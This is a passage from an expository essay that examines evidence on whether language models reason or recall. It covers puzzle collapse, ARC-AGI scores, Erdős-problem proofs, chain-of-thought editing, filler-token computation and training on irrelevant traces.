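The number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk, so even if a model's error rate per move is constant, its accuracy appears to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
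| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. A solver with a steady accuracy of a little over 99.3% per move would solve 18% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles. In 25 attempts at nine disks, it would solve none about 43% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that random token choice isn't the main cause, because R1 collapsed even when it was set to always choose the most likely token. That setting removes one source of error, but it doesn't help when the most likely token is wrong. They also point out that models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, despite getting past move 100 with ten. At a 1% error rate per move, half of all first errors come within the first 69 moves, so it would take many attempts to show that this difference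 is more than chance.

Compounding doesn't explain why chains of thought get shorter. It also doesn't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but usually went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the Web, which fits approximate retrieval. But River Crossing moves are also more demanding, because the solver has to check who is with whom in the boat and on both banks.

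The result with the supplied algorithm is less surprising than it sounds. Models had probably already learned the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it would not help if their difficulty was in carrying it out. The researchers added Checker Jumping to answer this objection, but the algorithm they supplied for it consists of trying each possible move and backtracking from dead ends. That leaves most of the search to the model, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow prescribed steps.

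### Testing the replies

The earliest reply was that the models ran out of output tokens. The programmer Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, described the puzzles as getting harder until this happened. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) calculated that at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not thirteen. Apple's team has since dropped the results for more than twelve disks.

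The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early, citing a response that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would only leave the list incomplete. It doesn't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, typically about a tenth of the way through a ten-disk solution.

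Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that no response reached a 30,000-token limit on puzzles of up to eight disks. Length limits therefore distorted the results for the largest puzzles but did not cause the collapse.

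Lawsen correctly objects that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had originally counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. They later removed those sizes and noted that their models already failed at three pairs. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, though it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

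The size of the boat explains this pattern. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating anyone from their agent. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and keep checking the rule. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles, and Gemini could follow a simple routine for nearly 200 moves.

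Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a textbook exercise. The program is the better answer for anyone who just needs the puzzle solved, but writing it is a different skill from carrying out the moves, so it doesn't show whether a model can do that on its own.

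*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had models make all of the more than one million moves in the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi. Each move was a separate model call, repeated until one answer led by k votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about (1/99)^k. A million-move run would then succeed about a third of the time with a lead of three votes and about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The experiment shows that single moves can be reliable enough for very long tasks. But the researchers divided up the task and designed the error correction, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can carry out a long procedure correctly by itself.

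### Later models and a related result

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong", that they came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The essay gives no figures and doesn't identify the quirk. The claim is plausible for the shrinking chains of thought, since a change in training could well alter when a model cuts its reasoning short. Kambhampati's alternative explanation is that newer models have extended an "inference horizon", the limit of the step-following they learned in training, without removing it. A rerun on current models would need well over eight disks to distinguish these explanations, because a model with a more distant limit would also pass the original test.

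The shrinking effort also appeared outside Apple's puzzles. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tal Linzen's group at New York University, gave models an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. For example, the rules "S becomes A B", "A becomes x" and "B becomes y" generate "x y". A program made up 200 grammars of up to 500 rules, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the problems. The answer is yes or no, so a model can't fail because the solution is too long to print.

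The eight models, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, mostly did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to nearly chance accuracy on large grammars. A correct method needs a longer chain of thought as the grammar and string grow, yet the models wrote less on harder problems. Where the researchers could read the models' reasoning, they saw models switch from a valid algorithm to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". Switching methods is stronger evidence that a model lacks a reliable procedure than making a mistake while following a correct one. The theory also predicts that any fixed token limit will eventually be too small, so some failure on the largest grammars was inevitable. Linzen told Quanta Magazine that he wants systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

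### A length test for addition

A curve of accuracy against length can fail to show which method a solver uses, even when the solver has enough room to write and no calculator. The two-column rule, which checks only one column to the right for a carry, gets about 65% of ten-digit sums right, 40% of twenty-digit sums and 25% of thirty-digit sums. A solver that uses real column addition but makes random errors in 4.2% of columns would score 65%, 42% and 28%. Distinguishing the two by their total scores would take thousands of sums.

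The errors make it easy to distinguish the rule from random slips. The rule fails only where a carry has to pass through a column that adds up to nine, and it gives the same wrong answer each time a sum is repeated. Random slips can occur in any column and usually disappear on a second attempt. A tester should therefore record accuracy column by column, repeat some sums, and include sums of equal length with short and long chains of carries. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) uses a similar design, putting arithmetic procedures in the prompt and varying both the number of steps and how deeply they depend on earlier results.

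Testers who use puzzles also need to confirm that every case has a solution and that a complete answer fits comfortably within the token limit. They should measure accuracy on single steps from correct positions, both early and late in the task, since a solver that stays 99% accurate at each step needs a different remedy from one that changes method halfway. They should report scores obtained with a calculator or a program separately. Good results on problems much longer than those a model trained on are strong evidence of a general procedure, provided that a short repeating pattern would not have been enough to solve them.

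## Setting problems that are new to the model

An altered or lengthened problem is still related to one the model may have been trained on, and the tester has to guess how closely. Other testers try to use problems whose solutions can't have been in the training data. They write problems after the developers have stopped collecting data, keep them secret, or choose problems that nobody has solved.

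New addition problems are easy to set, because there are so many pairs of ten-digit numbers that a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly new to the model. Only the numbers are new, though, since school textbooks teach the method. Guarantees that harder problems are new have the same limit, because they rule out a stored answer but don't show how much the model already knew about problems of that kind.

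### What each guarantee excludes

The training cut-off is the date of the newest text in a model's training data. Neither a problem written after that date nor its solution can be in the data. But competition setters reuse ideas, so the data may well include an older problem with much the same solution. Using the cut-off also relies on the developer reporting it correctly, and doesn't work if the model can search the Web. New problems are needed for each new model, because its training data may include the old ones.

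Secret problems can be used to test several generations of models, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Anyone who tests a commercial model also has to send the questions to the company's servers, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, calls one of its question sets "semi-private". Developers who have never seen the secret questions can still train a model on published samples of the same type.

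A model cannot copy a complete solution to an unsolved problem, provided the problem really is unsolved, but the literature may still contain most of the solution. We learn little from a model's failure on such a problem, since the best mathematicians have failed too. Answers are also difficult to mark without an answer key.

### School problems and olympiads

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about 1,200 new word problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to about eight percentage points, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but even the worst-affected models solved many problems they couldn't have seen.

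In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues set a harder test by giving reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. The problems required proofs, so experienced judges marked the whole argument instead of a final number. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%. Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both contests were new to the models, so stored answers can't explain the improvement. Learned olympiad techniques may explain part of it, although human contestants prepare by learning the same techniques.

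Secret problems can also come from research. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes First Proof, a test made of problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but never published or posted online. In its second round, thirty referees marked 39 proofs by four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

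### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging a system by its skill alone. A developer can buy skill at any one task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting, his formula is

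intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system's practice covered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the practice it had. Chollet measures all three by the lengths of programs. A lookup table scores zero because it can't handle anything not on its list. A child who learns to add from a few dozen examples scores far higher than a model that needed a billion, even if both then do equally well on the test.

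Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) to limit how much priors and experience can help a solver. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules are meant to require only what people know from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

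An equivalent test for arithmetic would use an invented operation. Suppose 582 and 631 make 124, while 386 and 472 make 759. The solver has to work out that this is column addition from left to right, with each carry going to the column on the right and the last carry dropped. A model that can add can already do most of the steps, but it must infer from two examples how to combine them.

Language models did poorly on ARC for several years. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a score above 85%, but the best entry reached only about 54%. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a semi-private set, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough.

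The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The foundation reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading models at release, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These games are also semi-private, so recalled solutions are unlikely to explain the scores.

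It is less clear what the rise shows about efficiency. Games have definite outcomes, so developers can build many similar ones and use them for reinforcement learning. Under Chollet's formula, that practice would count as experience and lower the score, but outsiders don't know how much there was.

### One model, two scores

Astra's score on the same test, on the same day, was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing long contexts. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It describes the state of the game, controls how much of the earlier play the model sees again, and passes on the model's moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models.

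The weights were the same in both runs, so Astra had learned the same things in training. The 37-point difference comes from how well it could use them over a long game. A person who plays without notes may forget a rule they discovered an hour earlier, but this doesn't show that they can't discover rules. Similarly, some of the low scores in March may reflect lost notes as well as poor inference.

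Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the extra software contributes. If it only summarises and stores the model's own observations, it works like a notepad, and 99.9% is good evidence of what the weights make possible. If it contained hints about this kind of game, its programmers would deserve part of the credit. Either way, the score measures the model and the software together, so someone who runs Astra in different software shouldn't expect the same result. 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

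### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can score well on new puzzles by using a different rule from the one the designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking models to state their rules. The team used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easy ARC-style puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

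In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the digit that arbitrarily labelled their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least common values and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

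| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | About 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | About 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | About 19 |
| People | 73 | About 7 |

The models in the table could run Python code. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be 26%, level with o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well under 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the digits as a shortcut.

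A stated rule might be invented after the fact. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing each rule with the grid the model produced, and the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is reasonable evidence that the model used the rules, though not proof.

The models must have inferred these shortcuts from the examples they were given rather than memorised them, since nobody is likely to have published a rule about the second-smallest of the rarest colour codes. The study therefore shows models generalising from new material, but in an unintended way that can fail as soon as the coincidence behind the shortcut disappears.

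Accuracy could also understate how well a model understood the puzzles. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

A shortcut should fail on some inputs, so testing the same rule on many inputs should expose it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open models. The most accurate model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either had a puzzle's rule and solved every grid or lacked it and solved none, the two percentages would be about equal. If its correct answers were spread randomly across the grids, it would solve all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. The results fall between these, as one would expect from a mixture of sound rules, shortcuts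 and copying mistakes. Even a solver with the right rule would complete all ten grids only 35% of the time if it got 90% of grids right.

### "Open" problems with published answers

Mathematical problems thought to be unsolved rule out stored answers only if nobody has already solved them. Most of the relevant cases involve a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

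A problem listed as open may already have been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, the student Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by a language model, for problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had searched through 700 problems with the status "open", solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

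A problem can also be open by accident. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* quotes Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. The proof was correct and new to everyone, but finding it was about as hard as solving a competition problem.

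### The unit-distance proof

OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 had neither weakness. The problem was famous, and most specialists had expected the opposite answer.

Erdős's construction starts from a square grid. Some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so from any point in a large grid, 16 steps have length √65. If we shrink the grid until that length is 1, each point has many others at distance 1. The Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers, describe such grids. The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have more symmetry, and uses deep results from number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

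*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter and somewhat more general version of the proof, which the nine mathematicians checked themselves. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. A later project translated the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, compared with 18 pages for the original proof, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the original could cite.

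Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used techniques related to this idea to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### A fixed list of open problems

To measure how often models succeed, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult from those still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean that passed an independent check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

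A score of two to zero isn't enough to rank the models. If two models were equally good, and only one of them solved each of two problems, the same model would solve both half the time. Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved the same two problems on every attempt and three others at least once.

| Problem | Question, simplified | Answer | Successful attempts |
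|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are all as close as we like to needing two? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n whole numbers involve a number of primes that outgrows log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
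| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as the growth rate in a standard problem about networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and may be the oldest of Erdős's open problems. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the required property, and if we keep doubling, the largest of n numbers is half of 2^n. The best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 of 2^n. Astra's argument shows that the fraction can be as small as we like.

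On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. This is some evidence against recall, because a model reproducing a stored proof would be more likely to repeat the same argument. However, the two disproofs of problem 1 turned out to be essentially the same.

Astra failed every attempt at the remaining 63 conjectures, and all the runs together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". The Lean requirement may hide some ability, because a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before formalising it.

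### What mathematicians have confirmed

A Lean check makes an error in a proof very unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. The check also doesn't explain the proof. Mathematicians have gone furthest in understanding the proofs of the unit-distance result and problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), a paper otherwise produced without AI, extends Astra's proof to a more general conjecture. Its authors wrote the adaptation themselves, and a Lean version is available. They had to understand the proof to extend it, so this is stronger confirmation than a report that the proof looks right.

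People were also making progress on the Erdős–Sós conjecture. *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026) notes that Reed and Stein proved it for large trees in very large networks, without AI and before they could have known of Astra's proof. Problem 1, on distinct subset sums, is at an earlier stage. In October, Hasratyan and Ruszinkó (2026) still described that conjecture as "claimed to be disproved" in *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, although a Lean proof existed.

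OpenAI's larger claims are harder to use as evidence. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but could learn little from its 166 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

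The novelty of that result is also disputed. Human mathematicians were close to a solution, and two of them allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the model had help that a search of the published literature could not reveal.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. These figures don't give a success rate, because several manuscripts may belong to one result and OpenAI hasn't listed the failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Experts soon found a significant error that led to the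 withdrawal of three papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable.

### Do mathematicians recombine too?

Every proof that people have examined closely relies partly on known techniques. A critic can therefore accept that the theorems are new and still maintain that the models retrieved and arranged the parts. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* describes the unit-distance result in roughly this way, saying that the model assumed Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The writer adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

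The objection that a model's proof uses known parts also applies to most human proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that human solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, that a small change to a known method can settle a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The mathematicians who applied the unit-distance technique to sums and products were also recombining existing ideas.

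The objection is stronger if it concerns how the parts came to fit together. If loose blending tends to introduce mistakes, as Bubeck argues, something has to catch them. In Epoch AI's runs, Lean could catch them, because the model could use it as often as its budget allowed. The model could therefore have succeeded even if most of the combinations it proposed failed, with search partly substituting for insight. The unit-distance proof is better evidence of reliable reasoning, because Bubeck dismissed Quanta Magazine's suggestion that Lean had checked the model's work. But OpenAI selected that proof from the results of a larger trial.

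Human mathematics may differ in two other ways. A mathematician reads a tiny fraction of the literature that goes into a model, so by Chollet's measure the person deserves more credit for the same theorem. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who checked the unit-distance proof, says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A fixed list of conjectures doesn't test whether a model can choose problems, though proving one may still require it to find its own lemmas. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the October release, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

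To test whether a model can invent a technique, researchers would have to withhold a known one from its training data. The unit-distance proof depends on a theory that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964. A model trained only on earlier text couldn't retrieve that theory, so it would have to invent the theory or a substitute to produce the proof. Assembling enough text from before 1964 to train a capable model would be difficult, but a proof from such a model would be much harder to attribute to recombination.

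## Testing whether written reasoning and reinforcement learning add to what is stored

The strongest results on new problems came from reasoning models. Long chains of thought and reinforcement learning could each give these models abilities they didn't get from pretraining, or just help them use what they had already stored. Researchers test the chain of thought by editing it, and test reinforcement learning by comparing the same model before and after it.

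### Editing the working

Suppose a model adds 4,736,205,918 and 2,895,471,366 by writing out each column. It writes that 8 and 6 make 14, puts down 4 and carries 1. An experimenter then changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" and lets the model continue. If the model relies on its written working, the next digit will be 7. If it still writes 8, it either recalculated the carry from the original numbers or never depended on the written one.

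Experimenters can also delete a step, shuffle the steps, or replace them with irrelevant text, then compare the answer, or its probability, with and without the edit. A step may have been useful even if the answer doesn't change, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the text. The answer may also change only because the odd text disrupted the model's processing.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in individual reasoning steps. They cut the chain off after the step, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with its full chain. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the change in probability that altering it causes in these two cases. If altering a step lowers the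 probability from 0.80 to 0.60 in one case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the other, the step scores 0.20.

They call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Even steps in which a model appeared to check its own work could be decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly affected accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After further training on 300 shortened chains, a smaller model kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of one third, although the abstract gives it as 66%.

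"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. Because the chain stops right after the step being scored, a line that sets up a calculation needed ten lines later can score close to zero. A carry that the model could easily recompute can also score close to zero. The pruning experiment is better evidence that chains contain a lot of padding, and it also shows that some steps matter.

### What a row of dots can do

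Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the whole chain of thought with dots. In their main task, the model sees a list of short strings of digits and says whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

A model with 34 million parameters, trained on ten million examples, was always right on lists of 12 strings when it had dots before the answer. Models that had to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

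Extra tokens help because each layer of the network does one round of calculation at every token, using the results from the layer below for that token and the earlier ones. Adding 100 dots before the answer gives the model 100 more places to work out parts of the problem, whatever the tokens are. However, results only move up through the layers, so a model with 60 layers still does at most 60 rounds in sequence. When the model writes informative words instead, each word goes back in at the bottom layer, so 100 written tokens allow up to 6,000 rounds in sequence.

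Dots add only parallel work, while words can also add serial work. Theory implies that, if a standard conjecture holds, some problems need serial work, such as working out the result of a long series of swaps. Column addition can be done in parallel despite the carries. All the columns can be checked at once to see whether each produces a carry by itself or would pass one on, and a further round of parallel work can combine the results.

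Pfau and colleagues found it hard to teach a model to use the dots. Half of their training examples contained written working that split the task into independent parts. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. When later steps in the written working depended on earlier ones, eight of nine models failed to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-3.5, gained nothing from the dots.

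Larger models can use filler, such as a row of dots, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as "if x is 51 and y is 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" Without written working, it got 31% right, rising to 61% when filler was placed between the question and the answer. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Counting upwards worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler before the question did not help.

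Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values from the network's activity at the dots. When the model added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were present but the total was missing. To check whether the model used these values, they copied the activity at the dots from one equation problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different value of y. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, but the model gave the answer to the first problem only 6% of the time.

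People who call the chain of thought an illusion may mean that its words don't match the computation, or that no multi-step computation takes place. The dots are evidence against the second claim. They contain no written reasoning, yet the model calculates intermediate values during them and then uses those values. In the equation problems, it can't have recalled y as a fact, because y depends on numbers in the question. Written reasoning can also match the computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on the same equations, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down.

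### Training on irrelevant traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before each path, the training text listed the cells examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. For some of the models, the researchers shuffled these lists, or traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a different maze's trace.

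| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, mazes without loops (%) | Correct paths, cave-like mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 |
| With loops | Swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 |

The irrelevant traces helped about as much as the correct ones, and sometimes far more, so teaching the model to search can't be the only way traces help. They may also help as dots do, by letting the network do more computation before it answers. Consistency seems to matter too, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced only a small share of the correct traces with irrelevant ones, and recovered as that share approached 100%.

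The result does not show that models trained on correct traces ignore them. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of such a model's correct paths came after a trace with no illegal operations, even though traces often run to more than a thousand tokens. A model could learn to use a trace when it is informative and disregard it when it isn't. That might explain why models trained on swapped traces did better on the caves, since a model that follows its own trace will also follow the mistakes in it. Altering a trace while the model is writing it, as in the carry example, would directly test whether the model uses it.

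The link between trace and answer weakened on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, where only about half of the correct paths followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning also weakened the link in one of the two models trained on correct traces, the one for mazes with loops. On the kind of maze it had trained on, that model's share of correct paths rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of those correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful chains of thought at all.

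On harder problems, by contrast, reasoning quality can improve along with accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, reinforcement learning on the hardest MATH problems raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and the paper's two measures of reasoning quality from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. A model is probably less free to write irrelevant steps when it needs relevant ones to solve the problem.

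### The "mirage" study

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the written reasoning a model learns in training carries over to new tasks. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the training text showed the intermediate step.

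The models were right every time on pairs of operations they had trained on. When they trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got the complete solution right 0.01% of the time. They wrote the intermediate step correctly but gave the wrong answer. In another test, models that had learned the operations in only one order had to apply them in reverse. They always gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result, but their intermediate steps were always wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

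This clearly shows that fluent written reasoning doesn't guarantee a general method. But the training was extremely narrow. Training only on four-letter strings does little to teach a model how to handle a fifth letter, whereas commercial models have been trained on procedures applied to inputs of many lengths. The failures were also easy to repair. The models learned the new task quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training, which suggests that they already had most of what they needed. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar failures, so the problem isn't confined to tiny models.

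The paper's theorem is compatible with any result, from complete failure to perfect performance, when the training and test problems don't overlap at all, as with four-letter and five-letter strings. The theorem's upper limit on a model's average test loss is its training loss, plus 2B times the distance between the two sets of problems, plus a small allowance for sampling, where B is the largest possible loss. The distance is 1 when the sets don't overlap, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

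Zhao and colleagues also describe a Gemini model that explained why 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. In The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the reporter found that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same question correctly, though one question is weak evidence about either model.

### Success in one attempt and in many

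Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's score on ten-digit sums from 10% to 95%. The model may have learned to add during this training. Or it may have already had a method that it used one time in ten, and learned to use it nearly every time. To distinguish these, researchers give the original model more attempts. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

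pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

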